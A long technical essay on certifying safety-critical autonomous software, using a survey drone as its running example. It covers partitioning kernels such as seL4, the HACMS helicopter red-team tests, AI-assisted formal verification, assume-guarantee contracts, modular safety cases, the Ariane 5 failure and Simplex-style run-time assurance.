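Without partitions, a fault in the least important program can make the most important one fail, so all the software on the processor has to meet the standard of the most critical function. By analogy with the aircraft rules, the drone's developer would have to develop all five modules to level A, including the camera payload. If the developer treats each module as a separate piece of software, it has to meet 5 × 71 = 355 objectives. With partitions, the camera can drop to level E, which leaves 4 × 71 = 284. The mission planner could also move to a lower level if a simple trusted monitor could override its decisions.

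In both designs the operating system must also meet level A, because any module may fail if the operating system fails. Partitions help here too, since the developer can concentrate the level A work on a small kernel.

Rushby also notes that when everything in an autopilot must meet level A, its developers leave out whatever is not strictly essential, which can include software that would make the aircraft safer, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot. A partition lets them add such software at a lower level. He also argues for partitions between two level A programs, because it is generally much harder to show that software has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job. A program can overwrite another's data and still work correctly itself, so tests of its own function may never expose the fault.

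Partitions also limit what engineers have to re-examine after a change. Suppose the operator wants new camera software that recognises cracks in the quarry face. If it fits in the existing memory and 3-millisecond slot, and sends no new signals, the earlier tests of the flight controller remain valid. If it needs 5 milliseconds, the developer has to take 2 milliseconds from another module or lengthen the cycle, and then check the timing of every module the new timetable affects.

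### The Unmanned Little Bird

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. *HACMS*, a case study by the US military's research agency, DARPA, describes how the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme used it to test whether partitions would withstand deliberate attack. The test is also relevant to safety, because an attacker who controls a partition can make its software misbehave in any way that a bug could, and can choose the worst moment to do so.

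The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, and the mission computer handles the camera and communication with the ground. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux, and the flight software was 20,000 lines of C. A "Red Team" of professional security testers compromised this version within an hour. Klein and colleagues add that the testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

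Boeing's engineers, with some help from the researchers, rebuilt the system in stages. In Klein and colleagues' simplified account, the engineers first moved all of the mission computer's software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, since everything was still in one compartment, but it let them divide the software later without starting again. They then split it into separate partitions for ground communication, the camera and the network, with narrow interfaces between them. Finally, they rewrote the mission manager, the encryption and the communication software to run directly on seL4. The camera kept its own copy of Linux, which the engineers expected to have weaknesses.

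Only the 10,000 lines of seL4, a small part of the finished system, had a full proof of correctness. The engineers wrote the new components in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors but does not ensure that a program does what its designer intended. The network software was ordinary C, and the flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered VxWorks acceptable because the flight computer had contact with the outside world only through the mission computer. DARPA reports that researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on an earlier test vehicle, a small quadcopter.

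The Red Team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The programme then gave the team control of the camera's partition, to represent an attack that had already partly succeeded. The team could not reach any other partition or disrupt anything outside the camera's. The programme repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board. The result was the same, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

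The published proofs support a narrower claim than DARPA's statement that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's partition. Klein and colleagues state that the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole system was still informal. Their proof about the program that sets up the partitions at start-up applied to a precise model of that program, not yet to its code. The flight tests are good evidence that these gaps did not matter, at least for the attacks that a skilled team tried. The Red Team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

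A compromised camera could still send false data to the mission manager through a permitted link. The kernel checks who may send a message but not whether its contents are true, so the mission manager has to check the data. The contract between the camera and the mission manager therefore has to cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

### What partitions do not contain

A fixed timetable works best on a processor with a single core, where only one partition runs at a time. On a multicore processor, several partitions run at once and compete for access to the same memory and caches. Suppose the flight controller needs 3 of its 4 milliseconds when it runs alone. If the camera payload is storing pictures from another core while the flight controller runs, waiting for memory may stretch those 3 milliseconds to 5, and the flight controller misses its deadline. The memory management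 unit doesn't prevent this delay, because the camera payload accesses only its own memory.

AMC 20-193, the European regulators' guidance on multicore processors, addresses this problem. Developers should identify every channel through which programs on different cores can interfere, and show that the software still meets its deadlines. If they can show that the computer keeps applications robustly separate in both resources and time, they may test each application on its own. Otherwise, when they test software that still suffers interference, they have to run all the other software too, in its final configuration. This requirement removes much of the benefit of the second version of Rushby's standard, under which a team could test its module among empty partitions.

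The configuration is another weakness, because the kernel enforces whatever its tables contain. If an integrator mistakenly gives the camera payload write access to the flight controller's memory, even a flawless kernel will allow the damage. On a large aircraft, the configuration files can run to many megabytes, far too much for a person to check reliably by eye. Even a system the size of the Little Bird's mission computer contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights. Klein and colleagues generated these settings from a short description of the components and their links, and also generated a machine-checked proof that the settings allow no other connections. A mistake in the description would still get through, but engineers are much more likely to spot it there.

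Partitions also have no effect on disturbances that travel through the vehicle. On many airliners, the autothrottle controls engine thrust and the autopilot controls the angle of the nose. Changing either affects both speed and flight path. Rushby quotes an engineer, Lambregts, who reported that the two systems constantly upset each other, especially in turbulence, sometimes until the ride became unacceptable. They ran on separate computers, the architecture that partitioning is meant to imitate, so a stronger partition would not have helped. Manufacturers reduced the problem on later aircraft only after difficult and costly development. Rushby thinks the boundary between the two systems was a product of history and in the wrong place, and that one function should coordinate thrust and pitch.

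### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, few developers could afford a fully verified kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the original verification of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year.

AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to write such proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

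Fuzz tests feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 existing fuzz tests into theorems. Each theorem establishes that a test program built from the library will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The theorems apply to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system with a fixed amount of memory.

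If the drone's camera payload used one of these libraries to compress its pictures, the proof would, under those conditions, rule out a crash in the code paths that the test program exercises. It would not show that the compressed picture resembles the original, or that compression finishes within the camera's 3 milliseconds. The seL4 proofs cover more, namely everything the kernel does and the separation of the programs that run on it. Comparing 20 person-years with a few weeks therefore overstates how much the effort of verifying a kernel has fallen, though the fall is clearly large.

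A Google DeepMind project is closer in ambition to seL4. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) used AI agents to prove that the machine code of Signal's messaging library has the main security properties its protocol is designed to provide. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 30 times as many as in the original seL4 verification.

Nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. But the checker does not test whether the theorem is the one the engineers needed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications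 and processor rules that people have to trust, more than twice the length of seL4.

AI can help with this part too. In the work for *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents found an error in the researchers' specification of a processor core and proposed the correct fix. They could find it because a second specification ruled out behaviour that the first allowed. An omission that both specifications share is harder to catch. If the drone's engineers specify that no partition may alter another's memory but forget to mention time, an AI model could give them a valid proof for a kernel that lets the camera payload starve the flight controller of processor time.

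## Contracts between modules and safety cases built in parts

With partitions in place, a faulty module can harm its neighbours only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly. Engineers still have to specify what each module can assume about the data it receives. They do this in a contract, which states the module's assumptions about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. If every module meets its contract and the contracts are compatible, engineers can argue that the whole vehicle is safe without re-examining the internals of each module.

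### The rules for contracts

Mathematically, a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of "behaviours". For the drone, a behaviour is the complete history of one flight, including the satellites in view, the position estimates and the true position at every moment. A contains the flights on which the assumption holds, and G contains those on which the guarantee holds. The definitions below follow *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026).

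Suppose the drone's state estimator assumes (A) that at least five satellites are in view and guarantees (G) a position error of at most two metres. A module satisfies its contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. The estimator must therefore stay within two metres on every flight with at least five satellites in view. On a flight where a quarry wall leaves fewer than five in view, the contract permits any error, even 50 metres.

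The contract places no limit on flights outside A, so engineers can add all those flights to G without changing which modules satisfy the contract. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) calls the result the canonical form, in which every behaviour belongs to A, to G or to both. Contracts in this form are easier to compare, because any two that accept the same modules and the same surroundings have the same A and G.

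One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A new estimator that needs only four satellites and stays within one metre refines the old contract, so engineers can install it without rechecking the flight controller. An estimator accurate to 10 centimetres that needs eight satellites does not refine it, because the drone may fly where only five are visible. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) includes a computer-checked proof that this test agrees with its more general definition of refinement.

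Composition gives the contract of two modules working together. If both contracts are in canonical form, the rule is:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside G₁ ∩ G₂)

Suppose a drone's flight controller guarantees that the drone stays within five metres of its path, assuming a position error of at most two metres and wind of at most 10 metres per second. The position estimator guarantees the required accuracy, assuming it has five satellites. Together, the two modules guarantee both the position accuracy and the five-metre limit. They still need five satellites and wind within the limit, but no other part of the system has to supply accurate positions.

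The last part of the formula for A removes this internal assumption. On a flight with five satellites, light wind and a three-metre error, the estimator has violated its guarantee. The flight therefore lies outside G₁ ∩ G₂, which places it in A, the set of flights on which the surroundings met the assumptions.

Designers can also work backwards from the contract for the whole drone. If they have already bought the estimator, an operation called the quotient gives the contract that the missing flight controller has to meet. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool for such calculations.

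### Why the reasoning looks circular

Suppose a designer lets the estimator use the flight controller's speed commands to fill the gaps between satellite readings. The estimates are then accurate if the commands are gentle, and the commands are gentle if the estimates are accurate. An argument that relies on both statements is circular. If the estimates are wildly wrong and the commands erratic from the start, neither module has broken its contract, because each module's assumption was false.

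The argument becomes sound once engineers take time into account. They divide the flight into steps of, say, 20 milliseconds and require each module to keep its guarantee at every step, provided that the other module kept its own at all earlier steps. If either guarantee ever failed, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both guarantees would have held at every earlier step, so the contracts would require both to hold at this one too. Therefore neither guarantee can fail. At the first step of the flight, each module has to meet its guarantee without relying on the other, which is easy here because the drone is standing at a known position on its launch pad.

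Circular reasoning about contracts needs a delay between cause and effect. If the estimate and the command from the same step depended on each other, both could be wrong at once without either module breaking its contract. Promises without a deadline cause trouble too. Suppose the mission planner promises to send a goal eventually if it receives a flight time, and the flight controller promises to send a flight time eventually if it receives a goal. Both could wait forever, with no first step at which a promise failed. Rushby recommends a rule by McMillan (1999) for circular reasoning about such promises, and checked its soundness with a theorem prover.

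Contracts written by different suppliers may also fail to match. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, observes that if two teams don't know about each other's work, each will guarantee exactly what the other assumes only through luck or unusual foresight. Each team can make a match more likely by finding the weakest assumptions under which its module still works, since these are the easiest for another module to meet.

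Rushby demonstrated the search on a "self-checking pair", in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. An automated tool looked for ways in which the pair could deliver a wrong result without raising the alarm. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that ruled it out and ran the tool again.

The search ended with four assumptions. An obvious one is that two faulty processors must not produce the same wrong answer. A less obvious one is that two healthy processors must not compute the same result from different wrong inputs, which could happen if the device that copies the input to both sends each a different wrong value. Engineers often simplify such an analysis by replacing the real calculation with a stand-in such as "add 1", which would have hidden this case because adding 1 to different numbers never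 gives the same result. A simple remedy is for each processor to pass its input to the checker as well.

### Rushby's argument for modular certification

Computer scientists developed this kind of reasoning to show that systems work correctly. Certification also has to show that a system cannot go badly wrong, even when parts of it fail. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby examined whether contracts could help show this too.

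He starts from the premise that regulators certify an aircraft as a whole. A supplier that sells the same engine controller for three aircraft therefore has to support three certifications, although much of the safety argument is the same each time. With modular certification, the supplier would make the safety case for the controller once, and each manufacturer would add only an argument about integration.

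Hazards can bypass the normal interfaces, as with Concorde's disintegrating tyre. The same tyre might pose no such danger on another aircraft, but the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft. Rushby therefore rejects certifying parts in isolation. Limiting the idea to software does not solve the problem. A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, and nobody can judge its control software without considering what the reverser does to the aircraft.

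He thinks a narrower version can work for programs in partitions. Engineers examine each program in the context of its aircraft, but they rely only on assumptions about the other programs, including assumptions about how those programs behave after they fail. For example, the reverser's software may normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but it must check that the data is intact and recent, and do something safe if it is not. Engineers may still have to assume that the engine stays under control, but this adds little work because the engine controller's developers have to prove it anyway.

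Rushby argues that a failed function can still provide a guarantee, because its parts need not all fail together. If the engine controller's software crashes, a mechanical backup might still shut the engine down safely. Such "abnormal" guarantees are only credible if designers also separate the parts within a function, so that the crash cannot disable the backup.

Engineers then have to establish three properties, under every combination of faults they have agreed to consider:

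- **Safe function:** the module does its own job safely.
- **True guarantees:** the module always delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- **Controlled failure:** a fault in one module does not lead to a worse fault in another.

For controlled failure, Rushby ranks guarantees by level, with level 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse behavior. Engineers rank faults inside a module in the same way. They must then show that if a module's own faults are no worse than level *i*, and every module it interacts with delivers level *i* or better, the module also delivers level *i* or better. This prevents a domino effect in which one module's failure causes worse failures in others.

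### A weak satellite signal

The drone's state estimator and flight controller can illustrate the rule, in the design where the estimator uses the controller's commands. They have two failure levels below normal operation:

| Level | State estimator guarantees | Flight controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Position within 2 metres | Follows the path and never accelerates or brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared |
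| 1 | Position within 10 metres, and a warning within 100 milliseconds | Leaves the path, stops and hovers |
| 2 | Height and orientation only | Descends slowly and lands where it is |

Near the quarry wall the drone loses the signal from some satellites, which is a level 1 fault inside the estimator. The estimator sends its warning and relies more heavily on the speed commands to estimate the drone's position. The flight controller responds by braking as hard as it can. During hard braking the drone's real speed no longer matches the commands, so the position error grows beyond 10 metres and the estimator drops to level 2. The flight controller then lands the drone where it is, possibly on the road.

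Checking the design against Rushby's rule reveals the mistake before the first flight. The estimator had a level 1 fault and its neighbour was delivering level 1, yet the estimator fell to level 2. One solution is to extend the limit of 2 metres per second squared to the controller's level 1 guarantee, so that the estimator's developers can rely on gentle braking. But the drone then needs 12² ÷ (2 × 2) = 36 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, compared with 12 metres if it brakes three times as hard, and the route planner has to keep that extra distance clear.

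The rule also limits the number of cases. If each of the drone's five modules can be at any of three levels, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of internal faults. Engineers who follow the rule need 5 × 3 = 15 proofs, one for each module at each level, although each proof must cover everything the neighbours might do at that level or better.

Controlled failure does not make level 2 safe. A drone that lands as specified can still land on a car, so engineers have to prove safe function separately, perhaps by keeping the survey strips well away from the road. Physical effects also need separate analysis. In *Modular Certification Research Activities*, Rushby gives the example of a thrust reverser, whose doors must not move while the engine's thrust is above idle. The programs controlling the engine and the reverser could both satisfy their data contracts and still cause this hazard together. Rushby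 sees no way to avoid studying the whole aircraft here, and the results become new requirements for the programs concerned.

Rushby's scheme is a reasoned proposal. He left the mathematical treatment of several failure levels to future work.

### Safety cases made of modules

If engineers can analyse modules separately, they may also be able to divide the safety case. Tim Kelly of the University of York worked out how to do this for shared aircraft computers. The functions on these computers may change many times, and rewriting a single large safety case after each change would waste the flexibility that sharing was meant to provide.

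In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001), an argument module covers one aspect of safety and has an interface. The interface lists the claims the module supports, such as "the flight controller is acceptably safe", and can leave out the detailed reasoning. It also lists the claims that other modules must support. For example, the flight controller's argument might need the claim that no other program can overwrite the controller's memory, which the kernel's argument would supply. Kelly advises writers to refer to the property they need rather than how it is achieved, so that a different kernel can later replace the first.

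This resembles information hiding, except that an argument module must expose all its evidence and context, even when they appear deep inside the argument. Context here means the conditions under which the module's reasoning holds. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) gives the example of one module that assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another that assumes 20–30°C. Each argument may be sound by itself, but together they apply only at 20°C.

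When two argument modules fit together, their authors record a contract between them. It names the modules, matches each claim that one needs with a claim that the other supports, and lists the context and evidence that the authors have checked for consistency. The consistency check is the hard part. For example, one team may have assumed that two sensors fail independently when it calculated a failure rate, while another team's diagram shows both on the same power supply.

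The contracts also show how far a change spreads. Bate and Kelly consider a safety case with an argument for each of two programs, one for their interactions, and one for the whole system. The table applies their three scenarios to the drone's camera payload and mission planner.

| Change | Arguments to revise |
|---|---|
| New camera software keeps all its existing promises | Camera payload |
| The camera starts to tell the mission planner when it has jammed | Camera payload and interactions; the mission planner's too, if the interaction argument can no longer give it the same assurances |
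| A new kernel manages memory differently | Possibly all four |

The scenarios show why engineers should settle the kernel's design early, since many other arguments depend on it. They are hypothetical, so they are not evidence of how often real changes stay local.

Kelly warns in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that when a safety argument is divided among teams, each team may assume another is dealing with a hazard, as happened with responsibilities in the A-7E software before it had a module guide. There may also be no one responsible for hazards that arise only when modules interact, so Bate and Kelly give interactions a separate argument module.

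Kelly also describes a commercial use for partial safety cases. Some operating system suppliers sell "certification packs" of raw evidence, which he compares to handing a house buyer a pile of building materials. A partial safety case would be more useful because it would contain finished arguments for the claims most customers need, such as the separation of programs in memory. European railway standards already recognise something similar. A safety case for the signals at one junction can refer to a general safety case for the machine that moves the rails, provided the junction meets the conditions stated in the general case.

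### What DO-297 allows

When Rushby wrote *Modular Certification*, US and European committees were working out how companies could transfer certification credit to one another. The result was DO-297 (2005), RTCA's guidance on shared aircraft computers. It allows "incremental acceptance", in which a regulator accepts parts of a system in stages and later stages build on evidence already accepted.

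Under DO-297, the regulator can first accept a module, which may be hardware or software, such as a computer with its partitioning operating system. It can then accept an application that runs on that computer, and then the complete set of computers and applications before it goes into an aircraft. The guidance also covers changes to accepted parts and their reuse on other aircraft.

Acceptance does not authorize flight, and the manufacturer still has to show that the installed system is safe on the particular aircraft. The regulator therefore continues to certify the aircraft as a whole, which is close to Rushby's narrower version. If the drone fell under these rules, its developer could reuse the accepted evidence for the kernel when the camera software changed, but would have to show again that the complete drone was safe.

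### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

The reliability of reused evidence depends on the conditions attached to it. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in June 1996, after its designers reused the inertial reference system that had worked well on Ariane 4. This module measures the rocket's motion and orientation. Rushby summarises what happened.

Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal velocity than Ariane 4. In the module's alignment function, this produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the unit failed. The flight control system switched to a second inertial unit, but that one had already failed for the same reason. The designers had made no provision for a second failure. The flight control system then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles of the solid-fuel boosters as far as they would go. The rocket and its payload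 were destroyed.

Rushby attributes the accident to a failure to record assumptions at interfaces, though he remarks that everyone sees it as support for their own favourite technique. The inertial unit's developers had assumed a maximum horizontal velocity. The designers of the whole system had assumed that a unit would fail only through a random hardware fault, so they could treat a double failure as very unlikely. If each unit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at random during a flight, both would fail on about 1 flight in 100 million. But the two units had the same design fault and met the same velocity, so if one failed, the other was almost certain to fail too.

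A contract could have caught the velocity problem at the design stage. If the assumption A had stated the maximum velocity, engineers could have compared that limit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory and found that the trajectory exceeded it. But someone has to realise that a limit exists before it can go into the contract, and a module's authors can easily leave out a limit that seems obvious to them. Kelly cites the same accident as his reason for exposing every piece of context in an argument module.

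The misread diagnostic data needed a different remedy, an abnormal guarantee that would let the flight control system distinguish a failed inertial unit from a working one. The velocity limit and the format of the diagnostic output both belonged in the interface because another part of the rocket depended on them once something went wrong. Without that dependency, they may look like internal details of the inertial unit, the kind that Parnas would hide inside a module.

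By that test, a module's interface has to state at least the following, however small its designers want to keep it:

| What the interface must state | Example from the drone's state estimator |
|---|---|
| The conditions under which the guarantee holds | At least five satellites in view, and a speed below 20 metres per second |
| What the module does when those conditions fail or it develops a fault | Sends a warning within 100 milliseconds |
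| How a receiver can distinguish valid data from anything else | A separate validity mark, so that nobody mistakes a test pattern for a position |
| How old the data may be | Up to 20 milliseconds |
| What the module has in common with its backup | Both estimators run the same software |
| Physical effects on other modules | Heat and radio noise from its receiver |

The estimator can still hide its sensor formats and its method of combining readings. If its developers replace that method and every line of the table stays true, no other module has to change.

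### Contracts for robots and learned software

Recent work on robots gives some evidence of which of these facts matter in practice. Many robots consist of separately written packages that communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which checks that messages have the right type, but this check is weak. For example, if a grasping module gives an object's position relative to the robot's base and a handover module expects it relative to the camera, the types match but the robot reaches for the wrong place.

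In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose contracts with six parts: the data a module exchanges, its behaviour, the resources it needs, its permissions, its recovery from failure and its compatibility with other versions. They tested the idea on integration bugs that others had documented. They reconstructed each module's contract from its published interface and ran a checker they had finalised before the test. It predicted 10 of 32 bugs in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while the best conventional checks predicted at most 19%. The checker raised no false alarms on the sound combinations of modules they tried.

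Most of the gain came from the resource and version parts of the contract. The resource part revealed conflicts such as two modules trying to command the wheels, and the version part revealed changes such as a renamed message that another module still expected. Statements about recovery predicted none of the bugs, because incompatible recovery shows up only while the robot is running. The samples are small, but they suggest that comparing documents is not enough to check abnormal guarantees. Engineers probably also have to make modules fail on purpose and watch how neighbouring modules respond. The checker does not test whether a module computes the right result, so a module with a correct contract can still be faulty.

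For learned software, a guarantee may have to be probabilistic. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, divide a team's task into subtasks, each with a time limit and a required chance of success. They prove that, for a broad class of tasks, the subtasks recombine into exactly the original task, and that a team meets the combined contract if each member meets its own. The proofs assume that idle members do not interfere with the active one, much as Rushby's argument assumes partitions.

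In simulated grid worlds, the teams trained by Klukas and Neary's method completed every final test in three benchmarks, and competing methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The method compares the contracts with success rates estimated from trial runs. Klukas and Neary state that these estimates are not certified lower limits, so the tests do not establish that the learned software meets its contracts in the worst case.

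Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply contracts to agents that use a language model to plan and act. They argue that such an agent needs three separately certified layers, because the facts each layer checks become available at different times. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent observes the world. The second checks that conditions are within the range the agent is certified for, once sensor data is available. The third prevents collisions and excessive force while the agent moves.

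If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Three layers that each work 99.9% of the time therefore all work together at least 99.7% of the time, even if their failures are related. Using this bound to guarantee no more than one failure in a million runs would require each layer to fail no more than about once in three million runs, which is a demanding standard.

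A second formula in the paper is meant to give a better lower limit by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. It leaves out the term for all three layers failing at once, so it is wrong when that can happen. Suppose the layers always fail together, in 0.1% of runs. The agent is then safe in 99.9% of runs, but the formula gives 100%. This matters because one language model may serve several layers, and a single misunderstanding could make them all fail.

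The architecture is a proposal, and Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities reliably. An agent's steps depend on one another, so standard statistical methods do not apply directly, and each new version of the language model requires new measurements. To make shared failures less likely, they suggest basing the layer that controls movement on a model of the machine's physics that shares no parameters with the language model.

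Such a system would combine different kinds of evidence, perhaps a mathematical proof for the flight controller and test statistics for the planner. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and colleagues, describes a rover whose developers verified each module by whichever method suited it and linked the modules through assumptions and guarantees. The participants considered it an open question how much confidence the combined result deserves. If only test statistics support the planner's guarantee, a proof about the flight controller that relies on it is no more certain than those statistics. The proof gives more assurance if the flight controller can keep the drone safe whatever the planner sends.

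## Certifying a small protective function around an unproven planner

A flight controller that follows its path perfectly will still take the drone across the road if the path leads there. To keep the drone safe whatever the planner sends, another program has to check each path before the drone flies it. This check can be simple even when the planner is a neural network too complex to verify, because it is usually easier to tell whether a path is dangerous than to find a good one. In this arrangement, called run-time assurance, a simple backup takes over when a path fails the check, and engineers can concentrate their safety evidence on the checking program and the backup.

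### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes its three parts. The advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify. The baseline controller may be slow or uncomfortable, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove safe. The decision module switches between them according to the state of the machine.

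On the survey drone, the mission planner and route planner together act as the advanced controller. The baseline controller brakes to a hover and, if the planners don't recover, flies home along a route that engineers checked before take-off. The baseline controller and the decision module together form a small protective function, which runs in its own partition between the route planner and the flight controller. Ten times a second, it goes through these steps:

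1. It reads the latest path and the latest state estimate.
2. It calculates the worst position and speed that the drone could reach before the baseline controller takes effect.
3. If the baseline controller could still stop the drone inside the boundary from there, it passes the path to the flight controller.
4. Otherwise it withholds the path and commands the flight controller to brake.

The switching rule in the third step lets the planner stay in control as long as the baseline controller could still keep the drone inside the boundary. The protective function would act too late if it waited until the drone was crossing the boundary, but the drone would never finish a survey if it intervened at the first sign of risk.

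Kobayashi and colleagues worked this out for a car that has to stop at a marked place on the shoulder of a road. A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop, so the remaining distance must never fall below that. The decision module tests this condition two control cycles ahead, assuming the advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can. It has to look two cycles ahead because the advanced controller will finish the current cycle in any case and will also control the next one if the module leaves it in charge. They found the rule while trying to prove their model safe in Event-B, a method for adding detail to a model in stages and proving that each stage respects the one before. The proof holds for almost anything the advanced controller does within the car's physical limits and the speed limit.

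### Stopping before the boundary

Suppose the drone is flying towards the boundary at speed v. A time t passes before it starts to brake, and during that time a faulty planner may make it accelerate at a rate a. The drone covers vt + ½at² metres during the delay and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes at a rate b. If the position estimate can be wrong by e metres, the protective function has to take over when the measured distance to the boundary falls to:

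d = e + vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher et al., 2020) uses the same expression, without the position error, for a race car following another, but subtracts the distance that the car in front needs to stop. The drone's calculation doesn't subtract anything similar because a quarry boundary doesn't move.

The drone flies at 12 metres per second, and its flight controller limits acceleration and braking to 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the delay is half a second, which covers the age of the estimate, the wait for the next check and the time the drone takes to tilt backwards.

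| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the delay | 12 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 6.25 |
| Braking from 13 metres per second | 13² ÷ (2 × 2) | 42.25 |
| Position error | From the state estimator's contract | 2 |
| Total | | 50.5 |

Braking alone takes 36 metres from 12 metres per second, so a designer who allowed only for that and forgot the delay, the possible acceleration and the position error would let the drone overshoot by up to 14.5 metres. A delay of one second would raise the total to 64 metres. A tailwind that cut the braking deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared would raise the total to about 65 metres, so the baseline controller's contract has to state the strongest wind in which its braking figure holds.

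The rule leaves the planner a good deal of freedom. At 6 metres per second the drone needs to be only 17.5 metres from the boundary, so a planner that slows down can photograph ground much nearer to it. Only the speed towards the boundary counts, so the drone can come within 2.5 metres of it when flying along a parallel strip.

Designers also need a rule for returning control. If the planner regained control as soon as the distance was sufficient again, it might steer the drone straight back to the boundary, and the drone would lurch back and forth. One solution is to require an extra 10 metres before the planner can resume.

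Similarly, the protective function should send the drone home when the battery's remaining flight time falls to the time needed to fly back against the wind and land, plus a reserve. A drone that is 960 metres from its landing site and covers 8 metres per second against the wind needs 120 seconds to fly back. With 60 seconds to land and 60 in reserve, it has to turn back when four minutes remain. The mission planner no longer makes this safety-critical decision.

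There may be further hazards that nobody has thought of. Stahl and colleagues warn that a supervisor that checks a path only for collisions would accept a bend too sharp for the tyres. They suggest listing every interface between the vehicle and its surroundings, such as the road, the weather and other traffic, and considering how a problem at each could cause danger. They acknowledge that the procedure can't guarantee a complete list.

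### What the interface has to carry

| Information | Sender and receiver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed path | Route planner to protective function | Speed at most 12 metres per second, with a time stamp; expires after half a second |
| State estimate | State estimator to protective function | Position, speed, current error and time of measurement |
| Warning | State estimator to protective function | Position error has risen to 10 metres |
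| Remaining flight time | Flight controller to protective function | Seven minutes in the current wind, including time to land |
| Path to fly | Protective function to flight controller | The proposed path, or the baseline controller's |
| Response applied | Protective function to route planner | Braking since 10:42:07 because of the boundary |

The limits and the time stamp on the proposed path let the protective function reject an impossible or outdated path before it calculates anything. If the route planner crashes, its last path expires and the drone brakes. Without the last row of the table, the route planner might calculate its next path as if the drone had been following the previous one, and so start from a place the drone never reached. Investigators can also use the record of responses to find out how often the planner needed correcting.

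The protective function adds five signals to the drone's original 10, which adds 25 questions to the failure analysis. But it also makes the questions about a wrong path easier to answer, because it limits the harm such a path can do.

The supervisor doesn't help if the planner can bypass it to reach the motors. Stahl and colleagues advise placing it at a bottleneck that every command must pass through. The drone's restricted design already has one, because the route planner is the only module that sends paths to the flight controller. The mission planner influences the flight only through the route planner, so one check on those paths covers both planners.

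The baseline controller does not always need to plan its own path. In Stahl and colleagues' design for a race car, the planner supplies two paths each time, one to drive and one that ends at a standstill. The supervisor checks both, and if either fails, the car follows the last emergency path that passed. The supervisor therefore never has to plan, and even the emergency manoeuvre can come from uncertified software.

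### The planner's assurance level

The protective function doesn't need information about why the planner chose a path. Whether the drone can stop in time depends on its position, speed and brakes, not on whether the planner is photographing a strip, avoiding a bird or malfunctioning. The planner's method can therefore remain one of its secrets, in Parnas's sense. Engineers can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the proof of the protective function, as long as the interface and the physical limits stay the same. Stahl and colleagues designed their supervisor with frequent software updates and continued learning in mind, since each update would otherwise require a new approval.

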